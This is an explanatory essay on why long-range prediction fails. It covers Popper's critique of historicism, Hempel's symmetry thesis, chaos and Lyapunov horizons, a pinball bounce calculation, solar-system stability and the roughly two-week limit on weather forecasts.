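# Limits on long-range prediction of complex systems, including AI

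## How can a law explain events without predicting them far ahead?

Long-range prediction is the attempt to work out what a system will do well beyond the present, such as where a planet will be in a thousand years, what the weather will be next month, or how an economy or a technology will develop. Some of these predictions are very accurate, but others fail however much anyone knows about the system, and philosophers and scientists have spent much of the past century studying why. Research can correct failures that come from ignorance, but three other causes are harder to remove. Small errors in the starting data can grow until the forecast is useless. A regularity that holds at one scale can fail at another. In human affairs, the forecast and whatever people discover later are part of the world being forecast. Scientists can therefore use a system's exact laws to explain everything it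 did last year, even though nobody can predict what it will do in ten years.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that historicists misunderstood astronomy as much as society. He used the name historicism for the belief that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history, and can do so by finding its laws or trends. In his view, a whole tradition, Marxism above all, rested on a comparison with astronomy. Since astronomers can predict solar eclipses precisely and far in advance, the argument went, a social scientist in 1780 who knew even half as much about society as the Babylonians knew about the sky should have been able to foresee the French Revolution. Popper published his critique as a book, *The Poverty of Historicism*, in 1957. In *Revisiting Popper* (2009), the philosopher of social science Daniel Little judged that it had become more useful since then, though he was less enthusiastic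 about some of Popper's other ideas.

### What an eclipse forecast needs

Newton's laws do not, on their own, imply an eclipse on any particular date. An astronomer has to add the positions and velocities of the Sun, Moon and Earth at some starting moment, the initial conditions. In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, drew attention to a further ingredient that is easy to miss: the boundary conditions, meaning whatever acts on the system from outside between the start and the event. In symbols,

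x(t₁) = F(x(t₀), b),

where x(t₀) is the state at the start, x(t₁) the state at the later time, F the rule that the laws supply, and b the whole history of outside influences between the two times. Measurement can settle x(t₀), near enough. It cannot settle b, because b runs right up to the moment of the eclipse and so is partly a fact about the future. Hempel's example of what could go wrong was an unexpected comet hitting Mars. Astronomers treat b as negligible and get away with it, but nothing they observe today guarantees that they will. Hence Hempel's advice to take "with a grain of salt" the idea that deterministic laws let anyone predict the future from the present alone.

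Astronomers are also lucky that they can ignore some real influences on a planet's motion. As Wilkins (1997) pointed out in *Predictions and Explanations*, anyone who computes a planet's position 10,000 years ahead leaves out small bodies, distant stars and the drag of the solar wind. The answer still comes out nearly right because those influences stay small on that timescale.

### Why hindsight does better

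Hempel had set out the underlying logic much earlier, with Paul Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The paper begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. The explanation combines antecedent conditions C₁, …, Cₖ (a glass tube, mercury in it, hot water around it) with general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together they entail E, the drop and the climb.

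On their account, prediction has the same form as explanation. Deriving E from the conditions and laws is an explanation if E has already happened and a prediction if it has not. Philosophers came to call this the symmetry thesis. It implies that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction had it been given in time.

Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that most everyday explanations are incomplete by that standard. A tyre bursting at high speed explains why a car overturned, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst alone. One of their cases is closer to Popper's revolutions. In the autumn of 1946 cotton prices fell so steeply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended business. Newspapers traced the fall to one large speculator in New Orleans who had started to sell, and to smaller ones who panicked and copied him.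 This explanation relies on the law of supply and demand and on some regularities in how people protect their money, which nobody could state precisely. It makes sense of the crash, but nobody could have used it to predict it.

Michael Scriven's 1959 objection came from evolutionary biology. Natural selection works through fitness, which is a relation between an organism and its environment. Biologists cannot predict the environment, so they cannot predict which lineages will prosper. But the same theory explains afterwards which ones survived. Leconte recounts the argument in *The predictive capacity of biological theories* and supports it with the biologist Ernst Mayr's remark that nobody looking at the reptiles of the Permian period would have guessed that most of the flourishing groups would die out and that one of the least distinguished would give rise to the mammals.

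Hempel ultimately defended only half of the symmetry thesis. He conceded that a good prediction need not explain anything. Repeated measurements, for example, can give excellent grounds for expecting the resistance of metals to rise with temperature without showing why it does. But he still held that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, and he defended this claim against another of Scriven's examples. Paresis, a form of paralysis, occurs only in people who have had syphilis, and only in a few of them. Scriven thought that the syphilis explained the paresis even though no doctor would have predicted it. Hempel replied that a necessary condition alone does not explain an event, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning the sweepstakes.

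An explanation in evolution could have served as a prediction if someone had known its laws and facts early enough, and much of the disagreement is about that condition. For the Permian reptiles, those facts are the b in the formula above, and they include millions of years of climate, competitors and accidents. A palaeontologist can recover some of them from the rocks, but a forecaster in the Permian would have had to guess them. Hempel can therefore be right about the logic and Scriven about the practice, and explaining is easier than predicting mainly because some of the premises are available only afterwards. Wilkins makes the same point about the weather, writing that meteorologists can explain last week's from its initial conditions and the laws of thermodynamics, though they could not have forecast it in fine detail for long.

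The philosopher Carol Cleland found in *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* that researchers often accept a hypothesis about a particular past event without any successful prediction to support it. In response to the symmetry debate, philosophers left prediction out of their theories of explanation for some forty years. Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, thinks this made the theories worse. She would treat an explanation as a tool that helps people come up with new predictions, without reviving the symmetry thesis.

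### Popper's argument

Popper's case against historicism starts from the observation that science ordinarily makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, then Y will happen." If a kettle is heated enough, the water in it will boil. If shortages, price controls and weak punishment occur together, a black market will develop. "If a company builds a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, then humans will lose control of it" has the same form, but a claim can have this form whether or not a law supports it. An unconditional prediction, which Popper called a prophecy, simply states that Y will happen.

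A prophecy can be scientific if it combines a law, "if X then Y", with the premise that X does happen. A physician who has diagnosed scarlet fever, for example, can predict a rash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that eclipse forecasts work the same way. Popper complained that historicists admired these forecasts without understanding how they were made.

A long-range prophecy usually needs a chain of conditionals, in which X leads to Y, Y to Z and so on. At every link, the forecaster must know that the next condition will hold and that nothing will interfere. If each link has a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, a chain of twenty holds together about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Popper, who gave no figures, argued that long-term prophecies follow from conditional predictions only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary,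 and recurrent", that such systems are rare in nature, and that modern society is not one of them. It follows that historicists cannot derive their prophecies from science.

He did not define the three conditions one by one, so they need some filling in.

A system is well isolated when outside influences are too weak to matter. The solar system is well isolated because immense stretches of empty space surround it, unlike a cotton exchange, which a drought or a war can upset at any time.

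A system is stationary when its rules and background conditions stay the same for as long as the forecast runs. Popper gave the life cycles of organisms as an example. A biologist can predict that next century's caterpillars will turn into butterflies by assuming that the species won't evolve much, but that assumption is poor over tens of millions of years.

A system is recurrent when it keeps returning to states like those it has been in before, so past records show what its future states will be like. The seasons recur, and so do eclipses, in a cycle of about eighteen years. Babylonian astronomers could use that cycle to work out likely dates for eclipses without a theory of gravity. History is partly recurrent, and Popper allowed that a student of past tyrannies might to a limited degree foresee a new one. But he thought history's most striking developments are unprecedented, such as those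 that follow a scientific discovery.

The successes of evolutionary prediction fit Popper's conditions rather well. Defenders of the theory have answered Scriven with examples of successful prediction. Mary Williams argued in the 1970s that biologists can predict what happens to populations even when they can't predict the fate of an individual, much as physicists do with large numbers of molecules. Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, and Leconte both cite parallel evolution in the bacterium *E. coli*. Populations from the same ancestor, under the same selective pressure for two decades and 30,000 generations, changed in similar ways, down to their genes. The experimenters kept other species out, held the conditions steady and ran several populations side by side. Evolution became partly predictable in this isolated, stationary and repetitive system, but the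 Permian reptiles did not evolve under such controlled conditions.

Popper's "only if" is still too strong. A lump of radium decays once and never returns to its earlier state, yet a physicist can say with confidence that about half of it will remain after 1,600 years. The decay of single atoms does recur, and physicists have observed it countless times elsewhere. A system that never repeats can therefore be predicted from parts that do, provided that the parts behave the same way regardless of the other parts around them. This is true of the atoms in a lump of radium but plainly not of people in a panicking market.

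### Laws and trends

Popper argued that the historicists also confused trends with laws. A law is a universal statement that G follows whenever F holds. A trend is a pattern in what has happened in one place over one period, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper counted evolution as a trend. He wrote that there is no law of evolution, only the historical fact that plants and animals have changed.

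Hempel distinguishes laws from other true generalisations with a test he took from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A law supports claims about cases that never arose. For example, the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that the oxygen in a particular cylinder would have expanded had someone heated it that way. But "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald", even if true, gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member. A bare trend also fails the test, since ten years of rising cotton prices do not show what prices would have done under a different tariff.

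In *Predictions*, Little considers projecting stable trends into the near future the most defensible kind of social forecast, but trusts it less over longer periods, when structures and behaviour have had time to change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation, Popper concluded that no prediction of any kind can rest on a trend, which seems too strict. His own reasoning explains why Little's rule works as well as it does, because a trend lasts as long as its causes do, and most causes do not disappear suddenly. To predict further ahead, a forecaster has to know what the causes are.

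Even someone who has a law needs a reason to use it, rather than another unrefuted law, for the next prediction. Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, gives the example of a boy with a helium balloon on an aeroplane waiting to take off. The boy expected the balloon to drift backwards when the plane accelerated, as most loose objects in a cabin would, but a physicist correctly predicted that it would move forwards. Popper rejected induction, the inference from past success to future success, and treated a theory's test record as a report on its past performance only. Salmon argued that this leaves no reason to rely on the better-tested law. Popper's ally John Watkins answered that choosing the better-tested law is rational because there is nothing else to go on. Salmon found this question-begging, and it is hard to disagree. The conditional predictions that Popper favoured depend on the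 choice of law as much as prophecies do.

In a Marxist reply to Popper, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx had not confused trends with laws, and that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist or that nobody can know them. The second complaint looks right. Popper identified what a scientific prophecy about society would need and gave good reasons to doubt that anyone has it. Anyone who makes such a prophecy therefore has to show that they meet those requirements, but Popper did not prove that this is impossible.

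### What a forecast can aim at

How much this matters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. According to Little, forecasts of a single event differ from forecasts of a range, a direction of change or a distribution over many cases, and he thinks single events are especially hard to predict. The collapse of the Soviet Union and the onset of the Great Depression, for example, both surprised the experts. A slightly different division into four kinds is useful for both physical and social systems.

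An exact trajectory is the hardest thing to predict, because it includes every state the system will pass through and the time at which it reaches each one. Any gap in our knowledge of the initial conditions, the laws or the boundary conditions can make the prediction wrong.

A statistic is an average or a frequency over many cases or a long time. Nobody can predict what a few particular molecules in a flame will do, but the flame's temperature is predictable. Ignorance about individual cases adds little error to a prediction of a statistic, but a change in the background conditions adds a lot because it shifts the average.

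An endpoint is where a system finishes, whatever route it takes. One has to know about the glass to predict that the thermometer's reading will dip before it climbs, but the water's temperature is enough to predict the final reading. Endpoints can therefore be much easier to predict than trajectories, but only if there is some reason for the different routes to converge. Without such a reason, forecasting the endpoint requires forecasting the trajectory that leads to it.

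A bound is a limit on what can happen. Galileo had puzzled over why a lift pump would not raise water more than about 34 feet above the surface of a well. As Hempel recounts, Galileo's pupil Torricelli explained that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe and can balance a column only that high. The limit holds no matter who works the pump or how hard, so nobody has to forecast either. But we can learn very little from it about what will happen, including whether anyone will use the pump. It also applies only to lift pumps, since a pump that pushes water up from below can raise it higher.

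Chaos undermines recurrence because tiny differences grow exponentially (Lyapunov exponents measure how fast), so a state that almost matches an earlier one can lead somewhere quite different. If a regularity holds only over a range of scales, a system that grows beyond that range is no longer stationary in Popper's sense. No society is well isolated from its own forecasters, whose predictions can change what people do, or from its own future discoveries, which Popper argued nobody can scientifically predict.

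## How do small errors set a limit on prediction?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and that could do the necessary calculations. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain for it, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. In the formula x(t₁) = F(x(t₀), b), the demon knows the initial conditions x(t₀) exactly, and because it knows about the whole universe, there are no outside influences b. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intellect. People know x(t₀) only to some number of decimal places, and in some systems the missing digits soon matter to the prediction.

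The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered by accident in the early 1960s that small errors limit prediction. He wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of weather, so he typed in numbers from an old printout. According to the American Physical Society, the new run lost all resemblance to the old one within a few simulated months. The computer stored numbers to six decimal places but printed only three, so Lorenz had typed 0.506 instead of 0.506127, an error of about one part in four thousand. (The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine gives the numbers as 0.785 and 0.785329 but otherwise tells the same story.) The program had no randomness, so the original six digits would have reproduced the original weather.

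### The horizon formula

Lorenz had run into chaos, the behaviour of a deterministic system in which tiny differences in initial conditions grow exponentially on average. Take two copies of such a system whose states differ at the start by a small distance δ₀. After a time t, the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states move apart. Strictly, it is the limit of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) for an infinitesimal δ₀ as t goes to infinity. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7.

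Suppose that the user of a forecast can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the horizon as the average time a forecast's accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The horizon therefore depends on what the user needs as well as on the system.

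The limit is hard to extend because T grows only with the logarithm of the initial measurement's accuracy. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately increases T by (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, no matter how accurate the measurement already was. For example, if the Lyapunov time is one day and the error starts at a thousandth of what the user can tolerate, the forecast lasts 6.9 days. Instruments ten times more accurate extend it to 9.2 days, and another tenfold improvement extends it to 11.5. If errors grew in simple proportion to time, each improvement would make the forecast last ten times as long.

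Exponential error growth alone does not make a system chaotic. If a bank balance grows by 5 percent a year, any error in the opening balance grows at the same rate, but it remains the same share of the total, so the forecast is no less useful. The states of most chaotic systems stay within a limited range. An error can grow until it is as large as that range, and the forecast is then no better than a guess.

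The logistic map, a crude model of an animal population, shows how small errors grow. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 per step, so errors double at each step on average. Two runs starting from Lorenz's 0.506127 and 0.506 reach 0.146 and 0.140 after six steps, and 0.005 and 0.804 after thirteen. The error grows unevenly. It shrinks about twentyfold at the first step, from 0.000127 to 0.000006, and shrinks again at the eighth.

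The philosopher of science Charlotte Werndl pointed out in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2009) that a positive Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinite time, so it doesn't guarantee that errors will grow over any shorter period. She thinks people often overlook this. Even in the equations that Lorenz published in 1963, a standard example of chaos, errors shrink for a while in some regions. The horizon formula is therefore a rule of thumb, and an individual forecast can last much longer or fail much sooner.

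### Pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, wanted to find a limit on prediction that would hold even for a superintelligence. He worked out an example that needs little more than school geometry.

Three round disks of radius R stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of L between each pair. A ball moves between them on a flat, frictionless board and loses no energy when it bounces, so its speed is constant. A player tries to keep it bouncing there for as long as possible. If the line of the ball's path passes a disk's centre at a distance b, and θ is the angle between that path and the line from the centre to the point of impact, then b = R sin θ.

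Now take a second path, parallel to the first and a tiny distance db to one side. This path meets the disk at a slightly different angle, θ + dθ. Differentiating b = R sin θ gives db = R cos θ dθ, so

dθ = db / (R cos θ).

The ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrives, so a difference of dθ in the angle of impact makes a difference of 2dθ in the outgoing direction. The two paths were parallel before the bounce, but now they spread apart, and they run for at least a distance L before they meet another disk. By then the distance between them is at least

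2L dθ = (2L / (R cos θ)) db ≥ (2L/R) db,

because cos θ is never more than 1. After N bounces, the error is at least (2L/R)ᴺ times its original size.

Heninger set the disk radius R at 2 cm and L at 5 cm, so the error grows fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so if one path leads straight to a disk's centre, the other misses the disk. He left out any error in the ball's velocity, which would make the prediction worse.

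Heninger started from the width of an atom because he thought that nobody could know the ball's position more precisely, even in principle. He argued that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is relevant at that scale, and that greater precision would make the ball's velocity too uncertain. He gave no numbers for this, and a simple calculation, which is not his, shows that the claim is wrong. The principle requires the uncertainties in position and momentum to multiply to at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a heavy object can have both a very definite position and a very definite velocity. If an electron's position is certain to within the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. For an 80-gram steel ball, the minimum is about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second, which is too small to affect a game of pinball.

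The quantum limit for the ball is much lower. If its position is uncertain by a, its velocity is uncertain by at least ħ/(2ma), where m is its mass, and over a time t this adds ħt/(2ma) to the uncertainty in position. The best compromise makes the two contributions equal, and together they come to √(ħt/m). *Realization of Measurement and the Standard Quantum Limit* (2015) gives this as the usual limit on how well someone who has measured an object's position can predict the result of measuring it again a time t later. For 80 grams and one second, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Starting from an error that small, the ball's path is predictable for

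N = ln(0.02 / (4 × 10⁻¹⁷)) / ln 5 ≈ 21 bounces.

Heninger's limit of 12 bounces is therefore not set by the uncertainty principle, but this hardly helps the player predict further. Knowing the ball's position millions of times more precisely adds about nine bounces. Predicting a hundred bounces would require knowing the starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres, and a proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across.

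The 2015 paper describes a way to get below √(ħt/m), which *Massive quantum systems as interfaces of quantum mechanics and gravity* (2023) calls "by no means a fundamental limit". *Quantum correlations between the light and kilogram-mass mirrors of LIGO* (2020) reports that physicists at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, have pushed the quantum noise in their measurements of 40-kilogram mirrors below that limit. But they were measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors hanging in a vacuum. With a rolling ball, uneven surfaces, heat and air would probably keep the error at the size of an atom or well above it, so 12 bounces may be an overestimate in practice.

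An error's growth rate can matter more than its initial size. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty makes it unclear which object will be hit next. They got 25 for bumper cars, 8 for billiard balls and less than one for molecules of air. The uncertainty starts out tiny for both the cars and the balls, but it grows faster for the balls. A billiard ball in their model has a radius of about 3 cm and travels about a metre between collisions, so each collision multiplies the error by about 70, compared with 5 for the cars.

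### From neurons to planets

Lyapunov times vary so much that knowing only that a system is chaotic is little help in judging how far ahead anyone can predict it. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in an experiment on connected neurons from guinea pigs, and they double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in a human brain during an epileptic seizure. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from healthy brains show chaos or just noise. *Formation of stable exoplanetary systems around pulsars by capture* (2026) gives the usual Lyapunov times for the solar system's planets, about 5 million years for the inner planets and 10 to 20 million for the outer giants. The table converts the doubling times for brains into Lyapunov times.

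| System | Lyapunov time | Time gained by measuring ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| Argon gas at room temperature | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds |
| Connected guinea pig neurons | 7–14 milliseconds | 17–33 milliseconds |
| Human brain during a seizure | 0.4–0.7 seconds | 1–1.7 seconds |
| Rotation of Saturn's moon Hyperion | 36 days | 83 days |
| Orbit of the asteroid Atalante | 4,000 years | 9,200 years |
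| Inner planets | 5 million years | 12 million years |
| Outer giant planets | 10–20 million years | 23–46 million years |

Chaos has little effect on eclipse predictions over a thousand years, because that is only a five-thousandth of the inner planets' Lyapunov time. Estimates of that time vary. In the simulations of *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021), the most common value was 3.7 million years and the average was 4.3 million. If it is 5 million, an error of one metre in the Earth's position takes about 130 million years to grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun.

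The practical limit is closer, partly because asteroids also disturb the planets. Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, put it at about 50 million years, or 58 million with the help of geological data. They calculated backwards to reconstruct the Earth's orbit during ancient climate changes, but the laws of motion work equally well in both directions.

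Zeebe and Hernandez were replying to Kaib and Raymond (2024), who thought the planets were less isolated than such calculations assume. In *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, Kaib and Raymond considered the star HD 7977, which passed the Sun about 2.8 million years ago. When they simulated a very close pass, the Earth's orbit more than 50 million years ago could take forms that earlier models had not produced. Zeebe and Hernandez ran more than 400 simulations that included the Moon's influence and the Sun's slightly flattened shape, which Kaib and Raymond had left out. They found that passing stars made no difference over the past 56 million years. Their model is more complete, so the 50-million-year figure looks sound for now.

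### Mixing

Bank balances show that growing errors are nothing new, so Werndl asked what chaos adds. Her answer depends on a property called mixing. In a mixing system, any bundle of possible starting states eventually spreads through the whole range of states, as a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. For any two sets of states A and B that each have a probability above zero,

P(in B now, given in A n steps ago) → P(in B) as n → ∞.

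In a mixing system, knowing that the system was in region A of its possible states long ago makes almost no difference to the probability that it is in region B now. Werndl calls sufficiently past events "approximately probabilistically irrelevant". She proposed defining chaos as mixing and argued that this irrelevance distinguishes chaotic systems from other deterministic ones.

Just past the prediction horizon, a forecaster can't predict the system's state to the required accuracy, but may still know that some outcomes are likelier than others. In a mixing system, that knowledge fades too. In the logistic map, for example, x is below one half exactly half the time in the long run. Someone who knows that x is now between 0.506 and 0.507 can predict the next few values closely. But the probability that the thousandth value is below one half is, for all practical purposes, 50 percent, the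 same as for someone who knew nothing about the present value.

Werndl's result applies to anyone who knows only that the state lies within some range, however narrow. It does not apply to Laplace's demon, which knows the exact state and so has no error to grow. It also does not establish how long the past stays relevant, which for some systems could be longer than they last. Her definition of chaos as mixing is open to dispute, because a system can be mixing without a positive Lyapunov exponent, which some definitions of chaos require.

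### What stays predictable

Mixing makes long-run frequencies easier to predict, because if the starting state eventually stops mattering, almost every starting state must lead to the same frequencies. The logistic map spends about 20 percent of its steps above 0.9 and about 20 percent below 0.1 from almost any starting value, including Lorenz's. A forecaster who has no idea what x will be at step 1,000 can still predict these proportions over a million steps.

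The set of states that a system visits can be predictable too. Lorenz's 1963 equations have an attractor, a small set of states that all solutions starting nearby approach and then stay close to. A forecaster can't predict far ahead which part of the attractor a solution will be near on a given date, but can rule out states far from the attractor. Systems that lose no energy to friction, such as idealised planets, don't have attractors in this sense.

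The planets are nonetheless far steadier than their Lyapunov time would suggest. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, cite a chance of only about 1 percent that Mercury's orbit will become dangerously elongated in the next 5 billion years, or a thousand Lyapunov times. They found that errors grow faster in some directions than in others. Certain combinations of orbital quantities change so slowly that errors in them grow over a characteristic time of about 500 million years. These slow quantities appear to keep the orbits near their present shapes long after the planets' exact motion becomes unpredictable.

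The Solar System's 1 percent depends on the period considered, whereas the logistic map's 20 percent is permanent. Mogavero and colleagues describe the inner planets as out of equilibrium. The range of orbits these planets might have keeps widening, which changes the odds, and most of the possible orbits eventually become unstable.

The odds also depend on whether we treat the Solar System as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, ran thousands of simulations over 5 billion years, shifting each planet at the start by no more than 2 cm. Adding passing stars raised the chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable by 50 to 80 percent. Pluto, completely stable without them, had a 5 percent chance of instability, and the Earth had a 0.2 percent chance of a collision or of leaving the Solar System. *Terminal instability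 of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss*, a 2026 paper, argues that the ageing Sun will shed its mass in uneven bursts, which could start to destabilise the outer planets before the shedding ends. Statistics from the present Solar System would be a poor guide to that period.

Long-run frequencies are reliable only while the background conditions hold, and a small change in those conditions can start or stop chaos. *Chaos in Humans* describes an experiment in which researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded the same way every time. Above 9 the response repeated every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 it became chaotic. The frequencies of responses recorded at 8 flashes a second would not help predict the response at 16.

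Some systems are also multistable, meaning that under the same conditions they can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, each with its own statistics. AI Impacts reports that chaos in the brain is often multistable, and that some networks of neurons switch rapidly between two chaotic states. A forecaster needs to know which pattern the system will be in before using that pattern's averages, and a tiny difference at the start can sometimes determine the pattern too.

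## How far ahead can the weather be predicted, and have AI models moved the limit?

Scientists have probably studied the limits of prediction more closely for the weather than for any other chaotic system. Outside the tropics, forecasts of day-to-day weather are useful for about ten days, and most estimates of the limit are around two weeks. AI models now match or beat the best physics-based forecasts, but the most striking evidence that they could predict the weather far beyond two weeks comes from experiments that relied on knowing the later weather.

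### Where the two weeks came from

*Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2024) traced the two-week limit to Jule Charney and colleagues, though meteorologists often credit it to Lorenz. Charney's group reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, put the limit for the largest weather patterns at 16.8 days, although he found a doubling time of only two to three days. Because the doubling times differ so much, the two estimates may agree partly by luck.

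Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested the limit with a much more detailed model, the one the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts used for its daily forecasts. For each of six starting dates, they ran ten forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as the real uncertainty in the data, and ten more whose starting states differed by a tenth as much. All the runs used the same model, so any differences between them came only from their starting states.

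By convention, a forecast is useful for as long as its map of high and low pressure, about 5.5 km up, has a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed map, after subtracting the normal values for the time of year from both. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues report that the best forecasts are useful for about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. They found that starting data ten times more accurate would extend this by as much as five days. In the horizon formula, a tenfold improvement adds 3.3 doubling times, so a gain of five days implies that errors double about every day and a half.

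One set of runs started on 24 December 2015, about two weeks before a cold spell in northern Europe. The main forecast missed the cold. Another run, from a very slightly different starting state, wrongly predicted that northern Europe would be a little warmer than normal and most of the United States would be extremely cold.

These limits apply to the weather at a particular moment. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) note in *Atmospheric predictability* that forecasters can predict some things about later periods, mainly by averaging over time and by using slowly changing parts of the climate. The limit also varies with the weather. Forecasting centres typically run about 50 forecasts from almost identical starting states, and when the forecasts stay close together, the weather is unusually predictable.

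### The real butterfly effect

If forecast errors always doubled every day and a half, each tenfold improvement in the data would add five days to the forecast, with no limit on how far ahead it could reach. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is not true of some fluids, even though their laws are deterministic. Their prediction horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) called this stronger claim "the real butterfly effect", also the title of their paper, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. Lorenz's better-known equations of 1963 are chaotic, but they can be predicted as far ahead as anyone wants if the starting error is small enough.

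The atmosphere has motions of many sizes. A cyclone contains clouds, each cloud contains smaller eddies, and errors grow faster in the smaller motions. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives the example of a model that forecasts cyclones seven days ahead and treats the air inside each 10 km box as uniform. Halving the size of the boxes brings smaller motions into the model. If errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the halving adds only 3.5 days to the forecast. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on, so the total never exceeds 14 days.

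The physics of turbulence suggests a slightly larger factor than one half, as Palmer had shown in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies. In Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, the energy at wavenumber k is proportional to k^(−5/3), which makes the speed of the eddies proportional to k^(−1/3). An eddy's turnover time is roughly its size divided by its speed, so

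τ(k) ∝ 1/(k · k^(−1/3)) = k^(−2/3).

Halving an eddy's size doubles k, which multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Now suppose that an error in eddies of one size takes one turnover time to spoil the prediction of eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies have a turnover time of τ_L, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches them after

T = τ_L (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ_L / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 τ_L.

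The first ten terms make up 99 percent of this total, so if the largest eddies are 5,000 km across, perfect observations of everything smaller than about 5 km would extend the forecast by only 1 percent. A wind of 10 metres per second takes 5.8 days to travel 5,000 km, and 2.7 times that is about 16 days. This is close to the usual limit, but a different wind speed or eddy size would change it, so the argument is better evidence that a limit exists than of how long it is.

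### Does the real atmosphere behave like this?

The sum is finite only if turnover times shrink quickly enough at smaller scales. If the energy is proportional to k^(−p), the turnover time is proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). When p is 5/3, each halving of scale takes 0.63 times as long as the one before. When p is 3, every halving takes equally long, so the sum is infinite. According to Leung and colleagues, Lorenz therefore expected no limit at p = 3.

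This matters because the atmosphere's energy does not follow a single rule. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, reported that the main objection to Lorenz's model was his emphasis on p = 5/3 at the scale of cyclones, where p = 3 fits both theory and observation better. The objection weakens his figure of 16.8 days more than his conclusion that the limit is finite. Zhang and colleagues cite growing evidence that errors in smaller weather systems grow much as p = 5/3 implies. The steps would then be equal in length at the few largest scales and get shorter and shorter below them, so they would still add up to a finite time. Leung and colleagues found signs of a finite limit even at p = 3 in their simulations.

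Shen and his co-authors are more sceptical. They reanalysed Lorenz's numbers and did not find a steady factor of 2^(−2/3), and they point out that his 1969 model was linear and not chaotic. They conclude that neither Lorenz nor Douglas Lilly, who proposed the turnover-time version of the argument, reliably established an upper limit for the atmosphere. Their criticism of the number seems fair. There is also no general proof that the limit exists. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether it followed from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion.

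Air is slightly viscous, so eddies have a minimum size, and errors smaller than that grow at an ordinary exponential rate. In principle, then, better data could still extend the forecast, even under the turbulence argument. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not help forecasters. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, its formulas imply that such errors grow by a factor of e about every 3 milliseconds, so each tenfold improvement in the data would add about 7 milliseconds to the forecast. The random motion of molecules would also soon make further improvement impossible.

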